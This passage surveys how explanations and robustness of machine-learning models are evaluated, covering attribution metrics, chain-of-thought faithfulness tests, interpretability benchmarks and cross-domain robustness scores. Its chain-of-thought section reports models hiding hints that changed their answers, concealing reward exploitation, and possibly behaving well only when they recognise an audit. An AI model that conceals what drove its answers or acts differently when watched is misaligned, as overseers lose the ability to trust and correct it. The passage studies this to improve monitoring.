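The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing only feature 3 lowers the model's score by 2 points and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1, while removing both lowers it by 19, so the third explanation scores best on comprehensiveness. All three metrics are correct by their own definitions.

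Metrics also conflict in larger comparisons. Tomsett and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, applied reliability tests from psychology and concluded that metrics for heat maps don't all measure the same kind of fidelity. Klein and colleagues built the LATEC benchmark, which scores 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics across several types of visual data and model. They found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make the ranking of methods unreliable. A claim that one method is "the most faithful" should therefore name the metric, the baseline and the kind of model.

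### What an attribution can't reveal

Better metrics won't help if the explanation lacks the information that the user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is often the case for methods with two common properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

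SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

Two models that use only income show the difficulty. Suppose an applicant earns £50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. Model A's approval score rises steadily from 0 at no income to 5 at £50,000, and keeps rising. Model B's score rises from 0 at no income to 7 at £30,000, then falls, passing through 5 at £50,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 5 − 0 = 5 in both cases. Earning more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, so a reader can't tell from the attribution which way the score would move.

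The theorem makes this general. A user looks at an attribution and tries to decide between two ways the model might behave near a particular input, such as rising or falling with income. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognising each behaviour, taking the least favourable model in each case. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

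The theorem assumes, first, that the feature varies over a continuous range around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the part of the range the user is asking about. Second, it assumes that the possible models can behave in any given way near the input and be piecewise linear elsewhere. Most uses of SHAP meet the first condition, and ordinary neural networks generally meet the second.

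These methods do describe a linear model correctly, because it can't bend like model B. The plain gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input itself. The user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly by changing the income and running the application again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a fairly smooth model responds to a 5% change in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature.

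The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks might behave better, so the paper also reports experiments on networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. The experiments tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods such as the gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

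The attribution in the example is correct despite the theorem, because 5 is exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Using it as advice would be a mistake. A bank could reasonably use SHAP to describe how a refused applicant differs from an approved one, but it should rerun the model before telling anyone that a higher income would help.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes giving one score to a whole group of features instead. In the refusal example, late payments and bankruptcy would together get the full score of 1, and removing both would confirm this.

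### Tests with known answers

When researchers don't know the correct explanation, they can build a test case where they do. They can write the model themselves, generate artificial data, or plant a feature in real data so that a model has to rely on it. The score can then be as simple as the share of trials in which the explanation ranks the right feature first.

Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model on images where the picture and caption always matched. They trained a second model after replacing 60% of the pictures at random, so that only the captions were reliable. To check what each model had learned, they tested it on the picture alone and on the caption alone. The first model was right 90% of the time from the picture and 50% from the caption, while the second was right 50% of the time from the picture and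 98% from the caption.

Sixteen people saw explanations of both models and guessed which half of the image each model used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with the explanation that minimised infidelity. Across all four methods in the study, lower infidelity was associated with more accurate guesses. This is some of the more direct evidence that a faithfulness metric can predict a benefit to people, but the best method had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it to changes in the left or right half, the only two possible answers.

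It is unclear how well results from planted features transfer to models trained on real data. A planted feature is usually strong, separate from the rest of the input and easy to name. A model trained on real X-rays may combine thousands of weak clues, many of them redundant, and a method that finds a planted caption may miss them. Researchers also have to confirm, as Yeh and colleagues did, that the model uses the planted feature, because a model may not have learned to use every useful feature in the data.

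If a method can't find one obvious clue, there is little reason to trust it with subtle ones. Passing shows only that it can handle the easy case, so a failure is more informative. A hospital could make the test harder and more relevant by planting a faint token in its own X-rays, retraining the type of model its vendor uses on them, and checking whether the heat maps reveal the token.

### Toolkits, and tests of the metrics themselves

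Two software toolkits, Quantus by Hedström and colleagues and OpenXAI by Agarwal and colleagues, are attempts to standardise this work. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in Quantus and 11 in OpenXAI. The Quantus metrics fall into six groups, which cover faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and formal axioms. OpenXAI concentrates on faithfulness and stability. Two of its metrics add random noise to the input. If the explanation matches the model, the output should change a lot when the noise affects the features the explanation ranks highest, and very little when it affects the others.

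Quantus is still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) took its faithfulness metrics from the toolkit, and *H-Sets* used the Quantus version of ROAD. Shared code removes the variation that arises when teams implement the same formula slightly differently. But users still choose the baseline, the number of features to remove and the step size, so two teams can run the same Quantus function and get scores that are not comparable.

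A method can also score well on some metrics because of its design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods automatically pass a test of whether attributions add up to the change in the model's score. SHAP would do well on this test, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would still apply to SHAP.

Researchers can also test the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues describe work by Chan and colleagues, who checked how often each metric preferred faithful explanations to random ones. MetaQuantus, a companion to Quantus, makes minor and disruptive changes to the model or the input. A good metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay nearly the same after a minor change and clearly differ after a disruptive one. This test finds metrics that are too noisy or don't respond at all. Passing it doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness, because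 a metric for the blurriness of a heat map might pass too.

### Defining the question first

Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) that researchers invent a method and then look for a metric, when they should first define what a correct explanation must reveal and then prove or test that a method reveals it. Their main concern is features that a model uses only to cancel noise.

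Suppose a scanner produces two readings, a and b, where a is a sign of illness plus electrical noise and b is the noise alone. A good model computes a − b, which leaves only the sign of illness. An attribution that gives weight to b is faithful because the model uses b, and it would generally score well on the metrics in this section. But b has nothing to do with the illness, so the attribution would mislead a doctor who read "b is important" as a medical finding, although someone debugging the scanner software would want to know about b.

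Shanklin and colleagues agree that the purpose has to come first, but doubt that any single definition of faithfulness will suit every purpose. They say everyone accepts that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but the word "faithful" doesn't specify what the claim is, which alternative inputs it covers or how a tester should combine the results. For example, a list of reasons might mean that the model's answer depends on them, which calls for comprehensiveness, or that they are enough to produce it, which calls for sufficiency.

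They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and lists the factors that contribute most to the difference. The official interpretation of the American rules forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, which gives part of the standard for judging such notices. This rule seems to settle the earlier case of the applicant with late payments and a bankruptcy. A letter that names only the late payments has perfect sufficiency but leaves out an equally decisive reason. Adding the bankruptcy keeps sufficiency perfect and raises comprehensiveness from 0 to 1, so a lender bound by this rule has good grounds to require both scores.

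## Scoring explanations that language models give and explanations of model internals

If the bank replaces its credit model with a large language model, the new model can write out its reasons before it gives a decision, and researchers can look inside it for the parts that produced the decision. Both kinds of explanation are now common, but the metrics for feature attributions suit neither.

To compute a metric such as comprehensiveness, a tester removes the parts of the input that an explanation names. Written reasoning might not name any, since a phrase like "this applicant's finances look fragile" matches no single item on the application form. The reasoning may also influence the decision, because a model that writes its reasoning first (a chain of thought) uses that text as input when it produces the answer.

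An explanation of the model's internals is a claim about the components between the input and the output. To test whether those components do what the researchers think, the tester has to change the components themselves. Changing the input, such as by deleting a late payment from the form, can't show this.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of written reasoning plants a cause in the question, so that the tester knows one thing that affected the answer. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer. The score is

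faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key in the question's metadata, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When models were trained to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

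In a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning scored 7%.

Young ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, with models acknowledging 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key but only 35.5% of those about their own earlier answers.

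DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure Anthropic reported. Young's hints were more explicit and the grading criteria were broader, so the higher score isn't evidence that the model had become more open.

Someone who sees only a model's final answer learns much less than someone who also sees its reasoning. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suspects models suppress the information, though a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning.

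Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question once without the hint and once with it. If a model changes its answer on 9% of questions when asked again without a hint, about 3% of hinted runs will switch to the hinted option by chance. The model that followed hints least did so in 20.2% of runs, so about one in seven of its switches would be accidental. Asking each question several times would show how often this happens.

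Tests that use hints cannot score a model that ignores all of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and expect it to become more common as models improve. Developers can also train models to do well on these tests. According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) in *Would this change your answer?*, the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

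Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as a model that argues for "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A.

### What counts as acknowledging the hint

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automatic graders marked the same 10,276 cases:

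| Share of switches marked as acknowledged | Keyword search | Keyword search, then a panel of three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints citing an expert | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints about the grading system | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

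Much of the disagreement is over what counts as faithful. A model might write that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. Claude counts it as unfaithful because it was instructed to check whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting the range.

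Which reading is better depends on the use. A mention is enough for a monitor that only has to alert a person to a suspicious influence. The loan officer needs the stricter reading, because the model in this example presents its analysis as independent even though its answer changed when the professor's opinion appeared. The study has no human labels, so it can't show how often each grader applied its own definition correctly.

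### Altering the reasoning

Another group of tests checks whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The tester can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, or replace it all with an ellipsis. If the answer stays the same, the tester counts the reasoning as unfaithful. The tester can also paraphrase the reasoning. If the answer changes when only the wording does, it must depend on something other than the stated argument.

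These tests can detect written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, but not influences that the reasoning omits. They can also make a model look dishonest when it just doesn't need the written steps. For example, a model that can add 17 and 25 without writing anything down will still answer 42 after a tester deletes its correct working. The answer may also change only because text that stops mid-sentence is unlike anything in the model's training, the same problem that affects images with deleted pixels.

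Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied such tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In three small models, at least 80% of the cases had failed. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of these failures, and in one setting it did so in 60%. They therefore argue that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list every influence on a model. Their automatic judge was poor at recognising when the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but the result held when they kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

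They also measured how the hint exerted its influence. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning).

Suppose the probability starts at 10%. If adding only the hint raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If swapping in only the reasoning written under the hint raises it to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on every task, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

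Their other argument is less convincing. They generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k switched responses mentions the hint. For one model it was close to 90% with 16 responses, which they take as a sign that the hint had shaped the reasoning all along. But a customer usually gets one response, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of independent responses would still reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, over 16 responses.

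### Predicting related answers

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues turn this into a score called normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If another model predicts 80% of the answers without explanations and 86% with them, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 30%.

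They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. For about 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

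This test needs no planted hint, so it works even on a model that ignores hints. But it can give a false explanation a high score. If a bank's model relies on postcode but its explanations cite income, and richer applicants live in certain postcodes, the explanations will improve predictions of the model's decisions while hiding the reliance on postcode that the auditor is looking for. The choice of related cases therefore matters, because only pairs that differ in postcode alone would expose the problem.

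The method can at least score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare the reasons models give with feature attributions put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and models as predictors.

### Testing the tests against known answers

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates cases with a known correct explanation by changing what a model treats as true. For example, one copy of a model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good metric should score the explanation that she is a researcher higher than the explanation that she is a lawyer. A metric's diagnosticity is the share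 of such explanation pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

None of the seven metrics reliably beat guessing across four tasks and two models. Paraphrasing came closest, with scores from 0.51 to 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other, so a metric's score on one model is a poor guide to its score on another.

The two pass/fail metrics scored almost zero, but this understates their quality because they often gave both explanations the same mark, and the study counts a tie as a mistake. Measuring the change in the answer's probability, instead of whether the answer flipped, raised the ellipsis test's score on fact-checking from 0.01 to 0.82. Altering the beliefs also didn't always work, especially in the analogy task. Even so, these results don't validate the metrics.

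### Circuits and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model by its internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that researchers associate with a concept, such as French text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes features, which describe activations in isolation, from circuits, which show how components act together across layers to produce a behaviour.

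The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, has two parts. The first scores methods for finding circuits. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The tester leaves the proposed circuit alone and gives every other component the activations it would have had on a contrasting sentence. If m is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", then

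f = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything replaced) / (m for the full model − m with everything replaced).

If the full model's preference is 4, replacing everything makes it −4, and the circuit alone gives 2, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. The tester calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots a curve. One score is the area under the curve, which is higher when circuits perform the task well. The other, called CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit with f = 1.2 performs better than the full model, which improves the first score but worsens the second.

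The best methods did far better than chance. On the Mary and John task with Meta's Llama-3.1, random circuits had a CMD of 0.74 and the leading method had 0.01. That method uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. On hard school science questions, the lowest CMD was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

The second part scores methods for locating a concept inside the model. Suppose researchers think that certain features store the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. The tester replaces them with the same features from 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If the researchers are right, the model should now answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. These are average scores for Llama-3.1:

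| Where the method looks for the concept | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the concept | 74% | 54% | 75% |
| Individual neurons | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 55% | 38% | 64% |
| The whole list of activations | 47% | 35% | 53% |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry ideally stands for one concept. In this benchmark, these entries were generally no better than neurons as units of explanation, although researchers had hoped they would be. The top method's lead is less surprising, because only that method built its features from examples of the concept. No method did well on the carried 1, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent it at all.

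### SAEBench and AxBench

*SAEBench* (2025) scores only SAEs, but in several ways. In sparse probing, for instance, a simple classifier predicts a text's language or a person's profession from a few SAE entries. High accuracy suggests that the concept corresponds to only a few entries. Other tests measure whether a language model can describe an entry and whether removing entries makes the model being explained lose knowledge of a subject. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls the benchmark's measures proxies for SAE quality, which it defines as how well the entries match meaningful features.

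In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe a known gap between how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how good its features are, and note that SAEs do poorly as a basis for probing. They also consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart, so they use artificial data with known features. On this data, one type of SAE improved its reconstructions without learning the true features, which a reconstruction score alone would not have shown.

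*AxBench* (2025) tests how well a model can be controlled by changing its activations. The model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its response. A language model grades each response for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and just asking for the concept in the prompt worked very well.

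Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. The low AxBench score therefore came partly from picking or naming the wrong features, so it does not measure the SAEs alone.

### When several circuits fit

A perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the true one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers could list and test every candidate explanation of a network. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also be interpreted in several ways, and incompatible algorithms scored 100% on the swapping test.

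Two different algorithms can fit the same behaviour. For example, a program that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and that not both are, or it could check for "first on, second off" and for the reverse. Both algorithms give identical outputs, so any score based only on outputs would be the same for both. The swapping test is stricter because it changes the intermediate steps, but the experiments show that even this may not determine which algorithm the program uses.

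Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit, although the behaviour was the same.

Any circuit that works may be good enough for someone who only wants to control a model. But if one circuit with a perfect score uses postcode and another doesn't, the bank's auditor can't determine from the score whether the model discriminates.

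### Is a standard emerging?

There is a good case for treating MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, as a standard measure. It fixes the tasks, the contrasting inputs and the formulas, keeps some test data private, and includes random circuits and a network with a known circuit as checks. Its scores clearly separate good methods from bad ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved on both parts of the benchmark, which would be hard to show if every team chose its own test. MIB and AxBench set different tasks, but both found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) weaker than simple alternatives.

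The opposing argument is that the benchmarks measure different abilities: finding components, locating concepts, building tidy features and steering outputs. No result shows that a method's rank on one predicts its rank on the others. The agreement about SAEs is also weaker than it looks, since Jørgensen and Hansen changed the result on AxBench while still using SAEs. The opposing argument seems stronger for judging a particular explanation. MIB has made real progress by making methods comparable on fixed tasks, but a method's high average score doesn't establish that its explanation of one loan decision is correct.

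One possible test for both written and internal explanations is whether they help predict a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of odd behaviour from ordinary use and edited the prompts to find causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model, with or without tools that read Gemma's activations, to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour.

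None of the three tools, one of which used SAEs, improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained an unusual behaviour into a model. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but rarely linked them. For one tool, an explicit statement of cause appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

The test excluded methods that intervene on a model's components, because an intervention would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The test therefore does not show whether circuits would help. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can edit the prompt can simply run the model again. The bank would need an internal explanation for questions that editing the prompt cannot answer, such as whether the model treated applicants fairly only because it had recognised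 an audit.

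## Comparing scores across domains and types of model

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of three products is the most robust: X-ray software for a hospital, a credit model for a bank, or a program that transcribes doctors' dictation. Each vendor reports how much performance its product loses when conditions get worse, but the vendors' tests use different changes, severities, datasets, metrics and pass marks. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that a difference in any of these makes robustness results hard to compare.

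### Units of change

Each field has its own way of stating how large a change is:

| Input | Usual measure of the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Largest change to any pixel value | 8/255 |
| Text | Share of words removed or swapped | 10% of words |
| Loan or payment records | Number of fields changed, or cost to the attacker | Three fields |
| Speech with background noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | 10 decibels |
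| Speech in an echoing room | Time the sound takes to fade | 0.5 seconds |

Even within speech recognition, robustness tests need two units. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) specifies noise in decibels and reverberation in seconds, and no formula converts one to the other.

Using the same numerical limit for every kind of input doesn't make scores comparable. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) applies a limit of 8/255 to six kinds of input, including photographs, audio and 3D points. This limit allows a slight change in colour in a photograph, but in a 3D shape it allows points to move in space. Percentages have the same weakness, because there is no basis for treating the loss of half the words in a text as equivalent to the loss of half the columns in a table. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability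 Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) tests noisy inputs by adding 10% to 90% noise to images and by removing words and table columns with probabilities of 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%, respectively.

Converting image and speech noise to the same unit doesn't make the scores comparable either. A change of 8 steps on a 255-step pixel scale is about 30 decibels below the full range, because 20 × log₁₀(255/8) ≈ 30. A deliberate change of that size to each pixel defeats most undefended image classifiers, but in the speech study, noise only 10 decibels below the voice had little effect on the overall error rate.

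In loan and payment records, it is unclear what counts as a small change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. They ask whether anyone could call a change from $200 to $201 imperceptible, or a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. *CaFA* (2025) standardises the distance, because a given change takes more effort in some fields than in others. Its successful attacks that also obeyed the database's rules changed 15% to 30% of the fields on average.

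Kireev and colleagues prefer to measure what a change costs the attacker. They also subtract this cost from what the attacker would gain, since a fraudster will spend more to get a $2,000 payment through than a $200 one. Money could therefore serve as a shared unit for attacks in different fields, but the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs. The measure also doesn't cover natural changes such as fog or background noise, because no attacker pays for them.

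### Units of loss, and correcting for chance

The losses have different units too. Speech researchers use the word error rate, which counts the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. A program that adds many words can score above 100%. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) found that the error rate of Canary, a model from NVIDIA, rose by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish, whereas accuracy can fall by at most 100 points.

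Two losses of accuracy can also mean different things. Suppose a two-class model falls from 90% to 80% and a thousand-class model falls from 80% to 70%. Both lose 10 points, but random guessing gets 50% right with two equally common classes and only 0.1% with a thousand. The correction for chance is

skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

| | Two classes | A thousand classes |
|---|---|---|
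| Skill before the change | 80% | 80% |
| Skill after the change | 60% | 70% |
| Share of skill lost | 25% | about 12.5% |

The two-class model has lost twice as much of its skill.

The correction depends on choosing the right chance level. If 85% of the two-class cases belong to one class, always naming that class scores 85%, and the two-class model's accuracy falls from 5 points above this baseline to 5 points below it. Attacks can also complicate the correction by pushing accuracy below chance. At zero accuracy, the two-class model's skill is −100% and the thousand-class model's is −0.1%. The correction also doesn't account for how much the inputs were changed, since one model may have been tested on images with thick fog and the other on images with a slight blur.

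Many published scores do not adjust for the accuracy a model would get by guessing. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) divides accuracy after a change by normal accuracy, on tasks with 2, 62 and 182 classes. If a model with 90% normal accuracy ends up guessing among equally common classes after the change, it scores 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 on the two-class task and about 0.006 on the 182-class task.

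As with AUC, the same score can mean different things on different datasets, even when the metrics share a range. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about tables, nevertheless states that its metrics all run from 0 to 1, "ensuring comparability" across datasets.

Named score bands help only if the reader knows how the scores were calculated. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) labels scores from 61 to 80 "Robust" and scores from 21 to 40 "Weakly Robust", and offers average-case and worst-case versions of the score. A model that scores 90, 85, 80 and 25 against four attacks would be "Robust" based on its average of 70 but "Weakly Robust" based on its worst score of 25.

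### Explanations of different kinds

Explanations are at least as hard to compare. Suppose three vendors explain the bank's credit model. One supplies a list of rules that gives the same answer as the model on 92% of applications. Another supplies a heat map of the application form with a deletion score of 0.40. The third supplies a paragraph that closes 30% of the gap between people's accuracy in predicting the model's answers and perfect accuracy. The bank can't rank the three explanations from these figures, because each figure measures something different.

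Of the 41 metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected, 25 apply to feature attributions. They found published uses of only 11 for simplified models such as rule lists, and of two for written explanations. They think 17 could work for written explanations, but most of these adaptations remain untested. Nineteen of the 41 metrics suit only one type of explanation. If a rule list is the model itself and not a summary of another model, there is nothing to measure its fidelity against, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest measuring predictive performance instead.

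Even heat maps can't all be scored with the same metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) leaves LIME out of its faithfulness tests on images because LIME's map only marks regions as in or out, while the metrics need a graded score. It also leaves out gradient maps because they aren't designed to highlight evidence in favour of the answer. When several metrics apply, they may rank the methods differently, as the LATEC benchmark showed.

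*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) tries to link written explanations to heat maps. It uses feature attribution to find which parts of an image and a question influenced the model's answer and which influenced its written explanation, then compares the two. The comparison assumes that the attributions are faithful. It could also miss a reversal of meaning, since "refused because of the debts" and "approved despite the debts" may depend on the same field. The bank would do better to give each kind of explanation to a similar group of loan officers and compare how well the groups perform the same task.

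### What the tester can reach

A score also depends on the tester's access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Suppose an open model gets 60% of images right under the full AutoAttack, and a closed product gets 70% right under Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that works without gradients. The closed product faced a weaker test. If the open model gets 75% right under Square Attack alone, it scores higher on the only one of these tests that can be run on both systems. That comparison is fair but incomplete, because a gradient attack might reveal more weaknesses in the closed product. Limited access also restricts which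 proofs are possible, since exact verification needs the model's weights, whereas randomised smoothing needs only its answers.

The tester's access to a model also limits the choice of explanation metrics. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 13 metrics need only the explanation and the input, and another 13 need the model's outputs or activations. Seven require the tester to change inputs, and six require the tester to change or retrain the model. The last two need a special set-up, such as data with known correct explanations. An auditor who can only query the bank's model can't scramble its parameters, so the audit may leave out a test that an open competitor failed.

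### Does one kind of robustness imply another?

These differences matter more because most of the evidence suggests that robustness is not a single quality, and that a model that resists one change does not usually resist others.

Corso and colleagues, at Stanford University, examined more than 500 models on three image tasks: recognising animal species, classifying land use from satellite images, and detecting cancer in tissue. They scored each model on five properties:

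- accuracy on familiar data
- robustness to distribution shift
- robustness to AutoAttack at a limit of 3/255
- calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy
- ability to recognise inputs unlike its training data.

For most pairs of properties, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was calibration and robustness to shift, which had a positive link on all three tasks. Accuracy and robustness to attack had a weak negative link.

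Before calculating these figures, the researchers sorted the models by training approach and subtracted each group's average, so that a few good methods could not create a correlation. A buyer who compares models from different groups might therefore see stronger correlations. For example, fine-tuning a large pre-trained model tended to improve calibration, robustness to shift and the recognition of unfamiliar inputs. Only training on attacked images consistently improved robustness to attack.

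The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University funded the work. The work's summary advises policymakers to decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use, and not to look for a single specification or test.

The broadest study of transfer between datasets is also about images. For *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Among the measures taken on familiar data, ordinary accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted data. Results under attack and under synthetic corruptions also correlated with accuracy on shifted data, but they added little predictive value beyond ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on other naturally shifted datasets was a better predictor than any of these.

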